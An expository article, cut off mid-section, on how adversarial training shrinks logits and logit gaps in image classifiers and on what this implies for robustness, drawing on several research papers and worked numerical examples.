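# Logit gaps and maximum logits in adversarially trained classifiers, and what they say about robustness

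## Logits, logit gaps and adversarial training

A neural network that classifies images computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit. In adversarial training, developers make the network harder to fool by slightly altering each training image to increase the network's error, then fitting the network to the altered images. The largest logit tends to be smaller in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones, as does the gap between the largest and second-largest logits. The smaller gap seems odd because it should make the network's prediction easier to change, and researchers have offered several explanations of how it relates to robustness.

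### From logits to probabilities

Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities, a function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

CIFAR-10, the usual test dataset in this field, is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In an invented example, a network computes these logits for one photograph: cat 5, dog 3, frog 1, bird 0, deer 0, horse 0, airplane −2, automobile −2, ship −2, truck −3. Softmax converts them to probabilities of 85.0% for cat, 11.5% for dog and 1.6% for frog, and the other seven classes total about 2%.

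The maximum logit for this photograph is 5. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) notes that people often read the maximum logit as a measure of the network's confidence. The logit gap is the largest logit minus the second largest, so here it is 5 − 3 = 2. The true-class margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest of the others. If the photograph shows a cat, the margin is also 2. If it shows a dog, the margin is 3 − 5 = −2, which is negative because the prediction is wrong. The logit gap and the true-class margin are equal on correctly classified images. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls the logit gap the "logit margin", but *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) uses "logit gap" for the true-class margin.

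Training needs a single figure for how wrong the network is, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In the example it is 0.16 if the answer is cat and 2.16 if the answer is dog. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write the loss in a form that makes its dependence on logit differences plain:

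$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k - z_y}\Big),$$

where $y$ is the correct class. The loss falls whenever the correct logit pulls further ahead of the others, and it never reaches zero. A two-class case in Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, brings out the consequence. With logits $t$ and 0, where the first class is correct, the prediction is right for every positive $t$, yet the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-t})$: about 0.31 at $t = 1$ and 0.007 at $t = 5$. Wider leads lower the loss long after the answers are right.

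Adding the same constant to all the logits changes the maximum logit but not the gap or the probabilities, because it multiplies every term in the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes the gap and the confidence but not the order of the classes, so the decision stays the same. Here is the cat photograph under both operations.

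| Logits | Maximum logit | Logit gap | Probability of cat | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As computed | 5 | 2 | 85.0% | cat |
| Plus 10 | 15 | 2 | 85.0% | cat |
| Times 3 | 15 | 6 | 99.8% | cat |
| Times 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 53.8% | cat |

A maximum logit of 15 can go with 85% confidence or with near certainty, so it means little without the other nine logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that multiplying a classifier's logits by a positive constant doesn't change its decision on any input. This includes altered inputs, so the rescaled classifier has exactly the same adversarial examples.

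### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is an image that a classifier labels wrongly and that lies within a stated distance of an image it labels correctly. Most work on logit gaps measures this distance by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can change every pixel value at once, as long as none changes by more than the limit.

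Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The customary limit on changes to each value in CIFAR-10 is eight steps, or 8/255, which is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, adopted this limit for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Researchers chose such limits so that no allowed change should alter an image's true label. Croce and colleagues grant that resistance to such small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

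The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, the attack climbs: it looks for a nearby image on which the loss is high. The attacker starts from a random point within the limit and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a list of numbers that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Every value then moves one small step in whichever direction raises the loss. Where the accumulated change exceeds the limit, the attacker cuts it back to the limit (this is the projection), and the cycle repeats. In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and the cutting back written as $\Pi$,

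$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of the full permitted size. The 2025 paper *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

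In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the perturbation that does most damage to the current network. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, which is to choose weights that keep the loss low even so. In practice the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, updates the weights on the perturbed versions, and attacks the changed network afresh on the next batch. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 against a limit of 8, on the 0–255 scale.

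Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, but Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD gets close enough. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is evidence about what gradient-based searches find, and they acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Adversarial training also lowered their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unmodified test images, from 95.2% with standard training to 87.3%.

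### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is, in principle, the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so researchers attack the classifier and count the images it still gets right. A weak attack can miss perturbations that cause errors, so the measured figure is an upper bound. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. In practice, robust accuracy therefore means accuracy under the strongest attack tried within the perturbation limit.

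More steps do not cure every failure. In some classifiers the gradients vanish or mislead, so that a gradient-based attack fails although adversarial examples exist close by; researchers call this defect gradient masking. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such cases without hand-tuning. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to flip:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss.
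- Auto-PGD on a ratio of logit differences, a loss that stays the same when someone rescales the logits.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and works only from the classifier's outputs.

Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases. The drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. AutoAttack remains a common baseline, and Le and colleagues compare their attacks with it.

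Adversarial training clearly helps under tests of this kind. Seguin and colleagues ran the two Auto-PGD attacks on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, for CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack was 0.00% with standard training and 41.5% with adversarial training.

Robust accuracy describes a classifier over a whole test set. The corresponding quantity for one image is the input margin, the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class:

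$$d_{\text{in}}(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)\},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. If the input margin exceeds 8/255, no perturbation within 8/255 can change the prediction. Ngnawé and colleagues note that exact input margins are out of reach for deep networks, and they estimate them by the distance to the nearest adversarial example that FAB finds. As a check, they compared the share of correctly classified images with an estimated margin above 8/255 with the robust accuracy from AutoAttack. The two differed by 1.3 percentage points on average for their CIFAR-10 models, which is close agreement for two separate approximations.

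### The logit gap divided by the gradient gap

The input margin is a distance in pixel values, and the logit gap is a difference between scores. Relating them requires knowing how fast the scores change as the pixels change. Shafahi and colleagues derive a first-order estimate, which treats each logit as a straight-line function of the pixels near the image.

Let $z_y$ be the logit of the correct class and $z_j$ the logit of some rival. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes $z_y$ by about $\delta^T \nabla_x z_y$, that is, each pixel's change times the slope of the logit in that pixel, summed over all pixels. The same holds for the rival, so the lead of the correct class becomes

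$$(z_y - z_j) + \delta^T(\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j).$$

An attacker who may move each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ makes the second term as negative as possible by moving every value the full $\epsilon$, against the sign of the matching entry in the gradient difference. Each entry then takes $\epsilon$ times its absolute value off the lead. Summed over the image, the loss of lead is $\epsilon \, \|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1$, where the ℓ1 norm is just the sum of absolute values. This norm is the gradient gap. The class switches when the loss of lead equals the lead itself, at

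$$\epsilon_L \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}.$$

The perturbation needed to change the predicted class is therefore about the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. The gradient gap can be small because both gradients are small or because they point in similar directions. In the second case, a perturbation that lowers the correct logit also lowers the rival logit.

A made-up example shows how much the denominator matters. Classifier A has a logit gap of 8 and a gradient gap of 800, so its ratio is 8/800 = 0.01. Classifier B has a logit gap of 2 and a gradient gap of 40, so its ratio is 2/40 = 0.05. Under the CIFAR-10 limit of 0.031, an attacker can reduce A's logit gap by about 25, which easily flips the label, but can reduce B's by only about 1.25, which doesn't. Softmax would still make A look far more certain of its answer.

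With more than two classes, the estimate has to be calculated for every other class, because the one with the second-highest logit may not need the smallest perturbation. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already used the same ratio in an attack that picks the class with the smallest value, steps towards it and recalculates. In the cat photograph, dog's logit is 2 below cat's and frog's is 4 below. If the gradient gap is 40 for dog and 100 for frog, dog needs a perturbation of 0.05 and frog only 0.04, despite frog's lower logit.

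The ratio is also consistent with both facts about softmax. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the numerator or the denominator, and multiplying all logits by a positive number scales both equally, so the ratio stays the same. The logit gap by itself scales with the multiplier.

To test the estimate, Shafahi and colleagues compared the share of test images with $\epsilon_L$ above the limit to the share that kept the right label under a one-step attack. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was 54.97%, and the measured figures were 56.22% and 55.57%, depending on the loss the attack used. On MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset with a much larger limit of 0.3, the estimate for the adversarially trained network was 56.73%, against a measured 95.25%. They call this a good ballpark figure, which is generous. Straight-line approximations get less accurate with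 distance. Even on CIFAR-10, the close match holds only for one-step attacks. Twenty-step PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 45.84%, about nine points below the estimate.

The weakness is that the gradient at the image may be smaller than the gradient nearby. Hein and Andriushchenko had addressed this in 2017 by dividing by the largest gradient gap within a radius $R$ of the image. The resulting ratio, capped at $R$, guarantees that no smaller perturbation can change the class. The guarantee is exact for a linear classifier, whose gradients are the same everywhere, but for deep networks the computation grows rapidly with the number of layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, states a more general theorem of the same kind, in which the guaranteed radius depends on the margin and on the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the outputs can change.

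In all these formulas, a smaller logit gap means less robustness. With A's logit gap of 8 and its own gradient gap of 40, classifier B would withstand perturbations of up to about 0.2. Yet Shafahi and colleagues measured both gaps and found that adversarial training shrinks them together, the gradient gap more than the logit gap. They suspected that the two are inherently linked, and wondered whether reducing the logits directly would also reduce the gradients. This leaves open whether small logit gaps help a classifier resist attack or only accompany small gradients.

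## How adversarial training changes the logits

The most detailed measurements come from Seguin and colleagues, who trained one type of network both in the standard way and adversarially and recorded its logits throughout training. Shafahi and colleagues had earlier measured both logits and gradients. Both groups found smaller logits and smaller logit gaps after adversarial training. But Seguin and colleagues also found that the logits on the training images become large late in adversarial training, which makes the change harder to interpret.

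### Training the same network in two ways

Seguin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar small photographs in 100 classes. Each run made 200 passes (epochs) through the training images, and they repeated every experiment with three random seeds. They divided the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The adversarial runs kept these settings but altered each training image with ten PGD steps of size 2/255, within the usual limit of 8/255. Each adversarial run took 18 hours, compared with 1.66 hours for standard training.

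| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.5% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, epoch 40 | 74.0% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 76.1% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, epoch 40 | 49.1% | 19.3% |

Accuracy under attack here means accuracy after the two Auto-PGD attacks. The full AutoAttack suite gave similar figures on the few models tested with it. The spread between seeds was below one percentage point in every cell, so chance in training doesn't explain the differences.

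The adversarially trained networks in the table are only a fifth of the way through training. Seguin and colleagues chose the checkpoint at epoch 40 because it gave the best results in their later experiments, where a second network learns to reproduce the first one's outputs. At that point the CIFAR-10 network still mislabels 19.6% of its training images, which affects the size of its logits.

### Small gaps with a long tail

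In standard training on CIFAR-10, the maximum logit rises quickly for nearly all training images, and the values soon form a roughly symmetric distribution around a high mean. For most of adversarial training, only a minority of the images have high maximum logits. The rest have low ones, so the distribution has a low mean and a long right tail.

Adversarial training changes the logit gaps in a similar way. With standard training, the gaps are large and distributed nearly symmetrically about their mean. In the adversarially trained network, the most common gap is close to zero, and few gaps exceed five. The gaps are better evidence than the maximum logits because adding a constant to every logit changes the maximum but not the gaps.

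A gap of five means that the network gives its first choice about 150 times the probability of its second, since $e^5 \approx 148$. Ordinary networks typically have much larger gaps. *ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to stop outsiders from copying a classifier through its outputs, lists gap percentiles for its own image classifiers, which, going by its description, were not adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10 the median gap was 14.4, a ratio of nearly two million to one, and the tenth percentile was 3.9. Only 2.4% of the images had a gap below one. Seguin and colleagues trained different classifiers, so these numbers only give a sense of scale, but a network with few gaps above five is clearly different from one whose typical gap is 14.

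The results on CIFAR-100 were similar. The adversarially trained network's gaps again peaked at zero, with few above five, and the standard network's gaps were much larger. The contrast was weaker than on CIFAR-10, though. The standard network's mean gap was noticeably smaller, and its maximum logits were less symmetric, with a somewhat longer right tail. Seguin and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to the difficulty of the task. The percentiles in *ADS-C* fit this explanation, with a median gap of 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 13.4% of the images having a gap below one. A hard dataset can therefore shrink gaps without adversarial training, but such networks are not robust, and the standard CIFAR-100 network in the table classified no images correctly under attack.

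### What happens late in training

On the training images, the adversarially trained network's maximum logits and initially small gaps grow after about epoch 100, when the learning rate first drops. By the end of the 200 epochs, both are large, and their distributions are mostly symmetric and look very similar to those from standard training. On test images, the gaps remain small, with the same long tail as before. Seguin and colleagues report that the network is still highly robust at this point.

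They suggest a connection with robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter had described the year before in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). In ordinary deep learning, training for longer seldom hurts accuracy on new images. In adversarial training, the loss on attacked test images rises after a certain point, even as the loss on attacked training images continues to fall. Rice and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150, the same schedule Seguin and colleagues used. Robust accuracy on test images, measured with ten-step PGD, reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end. It is therefore fair to call a fully trained network "still robust", since 48.6% is well above zero, but such a network has probably lost several points of robust accuracy since its best epoch.

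The sudden cut in the learning rate doesn't cause the overfitting. Rice and colleagues tried smoother schedules and got smoother curves but the same overfitting. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) also found severe overfitting after about epoch 130 when the learning rate declined gradually.

Why should overfitting make the logits grow? The cross-entropy loss gives a simple reason. Imagine a two-class network that gets a share $q$ of the attacked training images right and has the same gap $g$ on all of them. Its average loss is

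$$q \log(1 + e^{-g}) + (1-q)\log(1 + e^{g}),$$

where the second term is the penalty for confident mistakes. The loss is lowest at

$$g = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the network gets 60% of the attacked images right, the best gap is 0.4. It is 1.4 at 80%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Real networks have more classes and can give each image its own gap, so these values aren't predictions for ResNet-18, but their best gaps also grow with accuracy on attacked images. While attacks still cause many errors on the training set, large gaps increase the loss, which is how Shafahi and colleagues explain the small gaps of adversarially trained networks. Once the network has largely memorised the attacked training images, errors on them become rare and larger gaps reduce the loss. Training doesn't use the test images, so it doesn't raise their gaps as much.

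The same reasoning explains the long tail. Some images are so easy to recognise that the attack hardly ever changes the prediction, and for those a large gap adds little to the loss, even early in training.

The late growth is hard to reconcile with one of Seguin and colleagues' claims. They grant that images with small gaps are not themselves robust, yet they call small gaps "a necessary condition for high-confidence, robust responses". At the end of training, the network has large gaps on its training images. If it overfits as the network of Rice and colleagues did, it also resists attacks on those images better than at any earlier stage, because its loss on attacked training images has kept falling. Large gaps and robustness then occur together on the same images in the same network.

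The gaps stay small on unseen images, which are the ones that matter, and robust accuracy on test images falls while the training gaps grow, as it should if large gaps do harm. But memorisation would produce both results even if the gaps had no effect of their own. The late epochs do show that a network can be robust on images without having small logits on them. A description of an adversarially trained network's logits is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the epoch and whether the images come from the training set or the test set.

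### Gradients shrink more than gaps

Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with no adversary, with a weak one that takes two large PGD steps, and with a strong one that takes many smaller steps (forty on MNIST, seven on CIFAR-10). The logits clustered more tightly around zero as the adversary got stronger. Because the effect grew with the adversary's strength, it is hard to attribute to an incidental difference between two training set-ups.

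The individual logits, however, shrank too little to explain the whole fall in the gaps. If adversarial training only multiplied every logit by the same factor, such as one half, the gaps would shrink by that factor too. They shrank by more, so the largest logits must also have moved closer together relative to the overall logit scale.

The gradient gap fell much further than the logit gap on both datasets. Most of the reduction came from smaller gradients, though the gradients of different classes also pointed in slightly more similar directions.

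As the previous section showed, dividing the logit gap by the gradient gap estimates the size of the perturbation needed to change the predicted class. An image counts as safe at 8/255 if its gradient gap is less than about 32 times its logit gap. Almost no test images met this condition in the standard CIFAR-10 network. After adversarial training, more than half did, even though the logit gaps had shrunk. Below are these estimates beside the share of images that were still classified correctly under one-step attacks, for each of two losses the attacker might increase.

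| Network | Limit | Estimated accuracy | Attack on cross-entropy | Attack on logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |

On both datasets, the estimate correctly predicts that standard networks fail and adversarially trained ones mostly don't. The standard CIFAR-10 network still classified more than a tenth of the attacked images correctly, although the estimate predicted none. This discrepancy probably comes more from the one-step attack than from the estimate. A single large step can overshoot when the gradients change quickly from point to point, and the multi-step attacks of Seguin and colleagues left their standard network with no correct answers.

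The ratio is a much less dependable measure of how robust a network is. It is too high for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under twenty-step PGD. It is far too low for the MNIST network, even under a stronger forty-step attack, where accuracy was still 93.20%. An underestimate this large means that the correct class's lead usually falls more slowly along the attacker's path than the gradient at the original image implies. No single correction would fix the estimate, because the errors have opposite signs on the two datasets.

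This does not affect the direct measurement of the two gaps at the test images, but the ratio explains less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. For about 40% of the MNIST images, resistance comes from something that cannot be seen in the gradients at the image itself.

Shafahi and colleagues also examined the 1,024 units whose outputs the MNIST network combines into logits. After standard training, every unit was active for at least some images. After adversarial training, about 400 were effectively switched off. The researchers suggest that the network learns not to use features that an attacker could exploit. The count alone can't confirm this, but the inactive units may be one reason logits and gradients shrink together, since a unit that never responds contributes to neither.

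### Gaps among adversarially trained networks

Standard and adversarially trained networks differ in many ways besides their logit gaps, so it is more informative to compare networks that all had some form of adversarial training but ended up with different gaps. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) provides such a comparison, using a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

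They plotted the true-class margins of the training images at the epoch with the best robust accuracy and at the last epoch. With plain adversarial training, the margins had two peaks, one close to zero and one at larger values, which suggests a split between difficult and easy images. Their plot for standard training has no such split, but it isn't a fair baseline because they measured the standard network on unmodified images and the others on attacked ones, and an attack lowers margins however the network was trained. The adversarially trained networks can be compared with each other, since they were all measured on attacked images.

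Four of the methods that Kanai and colleagues tested adapt the training to images that are difficult for the network, for example by giving them more weight in the loss. The table lists the methods by their usual abbreviations. SOVR is the method that Kanai and colleagues propose.

| Method | Margins on attacked training images | Accuracy on unmodified test images | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
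|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Two peaks | 81.6% | 48.0% |
| MART | Sharp peak near zero | 78.3% | 46.9% |
| MAIL | Sharp peak near zero | 79.5% | 39.6% |
| GAIRAT | Sharp peak near zero | 78.7% | 37.7% |
| MMA | Sharp peak near zero | 85.5% | 37.2% |
| SOVR | More images in the large-margin peak | 81.9% | 49.4% |

When Kanai and colleagues ran the complete AutoAttack suite, all four methods with margins concentrated near zero were less robust than plain adversarial training, three of them by eight points or more. Most of them had looked more robust than plain adversarial training under PGD, a weaker test. A weak test can therefore overstate the robustness of methods that produce small margins.

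SOVR, by contrast, increases the margins. For the 40% of images in each training batch with the smallest margins, it replaces cross-entropy with a loss that treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question and penalises small margins more heavily than cross-entropy does. When Kanai and colleagues applied this loss to all the images, the margins at the end of training were 1.87 times as large as with cross-entropy. But robust accuracy was highest when they applied it to only 40% of the images. Beyond that, the margins continued to grow while the difference between training and test performance widened. As in late adversarial training, the large margins on the training images carried over only partly to new ones.

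Kanai and colleagues also counted the images whose margin was too small, given the size of the gradients there, to absorb a perturbation of 8/255. Methods with a high count on test data had low robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, SOVR had a lower count than plain adversarial training because it widened the margins without enlarging the gradients. Its robust accuracy was 1.4 points higher, a modest improvement but larger than the variation over three training runs. Changing the loss also changes other things about a network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin. Still, smaller margins went with less robustness among these networks, the reverse of the pattern between adversarial and standard training.

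### ImageNet and newer models

These measurements come from small images and from networks that are several years old. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published side-by-side comparison of raw logit gaps in standard and adversarially trained networks on ImageNet, or in models from 2025 and 2026. Seguin and colleagues say other datasets, architectures and training methods need testing.

A few studies have made related measurements. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) examined the logit gaps of NASNet-A, an ImageNet classifier. The smallest gaps were distributed essentially as they would be for random logits, so near-ties between classes are not unique to adversarial training. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared standard and robust classifiers on ImageNet, but it measured the difference between the top two softmax probabilities. This can't replace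 a measurement of logits, because with two classes, logit gaps of 7 and 14 both give the top class a probability above 99.9%.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the newest paper, describes adversarial training as "margin-enlarging", which is compatible with the older measurements of shrinking logit gaps. Its analysis combines the margin with a Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast the outputs can change, and a margin can grow relative to that limit while the raw logit gap shrinks. The evidence comes from testing a detector that flags images as possible attacks. At one setting, the detector raised false alarms on 93.6% of harmless images with a standard CIFAR-10 network. With an adversarially trained network, it raised false alarms on 32.2% and still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

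Training on ImageNet may not follow the same course as training on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues found far worse robust overfitting on ImageNet. With perturbations limited to 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% at its best to an average of 14.5% over the last five epochs. It is unknown whether the logits on ImageNet's training images also grow late in training, and whether the test-set gaps stay small as they do on CIFAR-10.

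## The view that small gaps themselves protect a classifier

Seguin and colleagues argue that small logit gaps help make a classifier robust, and they built a mathematical model to explain how. The usual reasoning is that a smaller gap is easier for an attacker to overcome. Their view can be right only if shrinking the gap also makes the logits respond less to an attack, by more than enough to make up for the smaller gap.

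### Near-ties between classes

An earlier account also attributed adversarial errors to logit gaps, but to small ones. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues measured adversarial error, the accuracy that a classifier loses under attack, for perturbations of increasing size $\epsilon$. While $\epsilon$ was small, the error grew roughly as $\epsilon^B$, with $B$ between 0.9 and 1.3 under FGSM and PGD, so doubling a small perturbation about doubled the error. This held for linear classifiers, for ImageNet networks with and without adversarial training, and even for a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. The exponent depends on the attack, and was 1.8 to 2.5 for one that pushes towards the least likely class.

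To explain it, they analysed a single step of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ along the gradient of the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}.$$

To a first approximation, this step changes each logit $z_i$ by $\epsilon\,\Gamma_i$, where $\Gamma_i$ is the rate at which that logit changes in the direction of the attack. If class 1 has the largest logit, class $j$ overtakes it at

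$$\hat\epsilon_j = \frac{z_1 - z_j}{\Gamma_j - \Gamma_1}.$$

This is again a logit difference divided by the rate at which the attack closes it. Cubuk and colleagues simplified this by replacing each image's rates with averages over the dataset and considering only the second-ranked class, because it was the first to catch up in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks. The error at $\epsilon$ is then the share of images whose logit gap is smaller than $\epsilon$ times a constant.

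If logits were independent random numbers, the density of gaps between the largest and second-largest logits would approach a positive constant as the gap shrinks. Ties between the largest and third-largest would be rarer, since the second-largest must lie between them. When the density is constant, the number of gaps below a small threshold grows in proportion to the threshold, and the error grows in proportion to $\epsilon$. Cubuk and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are common because many images have near-ties.

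The 2018 workshop abstract of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* claims that the distribution of logit differences has the same functional form for every architecture, dataset and training method, and throughout training. Taken at face value, this contradicts the large differences that Seguin and colleagues measured between standard and adversarial training. But the derivation only supports a claim about the distribution's shape near zero. The height of the density there and the average rates can still vary between networks, and these determine how many errors an attack causes. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2 on the 0–255 scale, the ImageNet networks' accuracy fell by between 10% and 25%. It fell less for NASNet-A, which had no adversarial training, than for two networks trained on single-step adversarial examples, although that training did protect against larger perturbations.

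The straight-line growth is also weak evidence that gaps are the cause. If input margins vary smoothly from image to image and some are close to zero, the share of images with a margin below $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $\epsilon$, regardless of the logits.

Cubuk and colleagues tried to widen the gaps by penalising uncertain predictions during training. On MNIST this improved accuracy against attacks that used the network's gradients, but didn't significantly improve it against attacks prepared without them. That pattern suggests gradient masking, so the experiment doesn't show that wider gaps help.

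The averaging step treats the response to an attack as fixed for a given network, so a wider gap always makes an image safer within that network. But the response varies between networks, and adversarial training reduces both the response and the gaps. Anyone who thinks that small gaps themselves protect a classifier has to claim that the response depends on the gaps.

### A possible link between gaps and gradients

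Widening the logit gap is the most obvious way to raise the ratio of logit gap to gradient gap, but whenever adversarial training shrank the gradients, it also narrowed the logit gap. Shafahi and colleagues therefore suspected that the two are inherently linked, and that pushing the logits down might also shrink the gradients.

There is good reason to expect some link between gap size and robustness, because larger gaps require the logits to change faster between images of different classes. Suppose two training images from different classes are a distance $D$ apart, and the logit for each image's own class exceeds the logit for the other's class by $g$. Along the straight line from one image to the other, the difference between these two logits goes from $g$ to $-g$, so somewhere it must change at a rate of at least $2g/D$.

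Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) prove in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* that if a network is flexible enough to produce any logits on the training images, cross-entropy is lowest when at least one logit is infinite. No finite Lipschitz constant can then limit how fast the logits change. They conclude that robust networks need finite logits, which fits the smaller logits found after adversarial training.

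But the link also has to be strong. Dividing the lead $g$ by the slope $2g/D$ gives $D/2$, whatever the size of $g$. Halving the leads therefore halves the slope that the network needs, but leaves the best achievable input margin the same. Kanai and colleagues similarly concede that infinitely steep logits don't immediately make a network vulnerable, because the gaps are infinite too. If the slope is already limited, larger margins are an advantage. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) trains networks with constrained weights and a loss that penalizes margins below a minimum, because its robustness guarantee requires the margin to exceed an amount proportional to the Lipschitz constant and the perturbation size.

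How strong the link must be is easy to state. Suppose the gradient gap is proportional to $g^p$, where $g$ is now the logit gap. The perturbation needed to change the prediction is then proportional to

$$\frac{g}{g^p} = g^{1-p}.$$

Halving the gap halves the perturbation an attacker needs if $p = 0$, as in Cubuk and colleagues' averages, and makes no difference if $p = 1$. Small gaps protect a classifier only if $p$ is greater than 1. If $p = 2$, for example, halving the gap doubles the perturbation needed.

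Adversarial training shrinks the gradient gap more than the logit gap, as a value of $p$ above 1 would imply. But it also rewards small gradients directly, so this can't show that the smaller logit gap caused the smaller gradient gap. When Shafahi and colleagues used only label smoothing to shrink the gaps on MNIST, the fall in the logit gap fully offset the fall in the gradient gap.

### The analytical model

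Seguin and colleagues tried to derive the stronger link mathematically. The model in their appendix implies that the damage from an attack grows with the square of the logit gap, which corresponds to $p = 2$.

Real logits come from a computation too complex to solve analytically, so the model replaces them with surrogate logits. For each training image, it keeps the network's predicted class and maximum logit, $\beta$. It then sets the other logits to minimise cross-entropy while keeping them all below $\beta$. The surrogates therefore give the same predictions as the network, including the wrong ones.

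To find this minimum, Seguin and colleagues approximated the loss with a Taylor series in powers of the other logits, up to the third power. They assumed that these logits are small enough relative to $\beta$ that $\ell^4$ is much smaller than $\beta^4$, where $\ell$ is their combined Euclidean length. The solutions follow.

- On a correctly classified image, all the other logits have the same value, $f(\beta)$, and the logit gap is $\beta - f(\beta)$.
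- On a misclassified image, the correct class has the logit $g(\beta)$ and the remaining classes share a value $\psi(\beta)$. The logit gap is $\beta - g(\beta)$.

The solution for misclassified images exists only when $\beta$ exceeds about 3.5. Seguin and colleagues note with surprise that the average maximum logit in their adversarially trained networks is close to this threshold.

They then assigned one typical maximum logit to all correctly classified images and another to all misclassified images. The loss was low when the network had large gaps on the images it classified correctly, and also when it had small to moderate gaps on those images and small gaps on its errors. A network can therefore fit its training data reasonably well without large gaps. The remaining question is which of the two arrangements better withstands an attack.

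The model uses the same attack as Cubuk and colleagues, a single step of fixed length along the loss gradient. The effect depends on the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each logit changes with each pixel. Seguin and colleagues fitted a linear map from the pixels to the surrogate logits over the whole training set and used it to estimate these rates.

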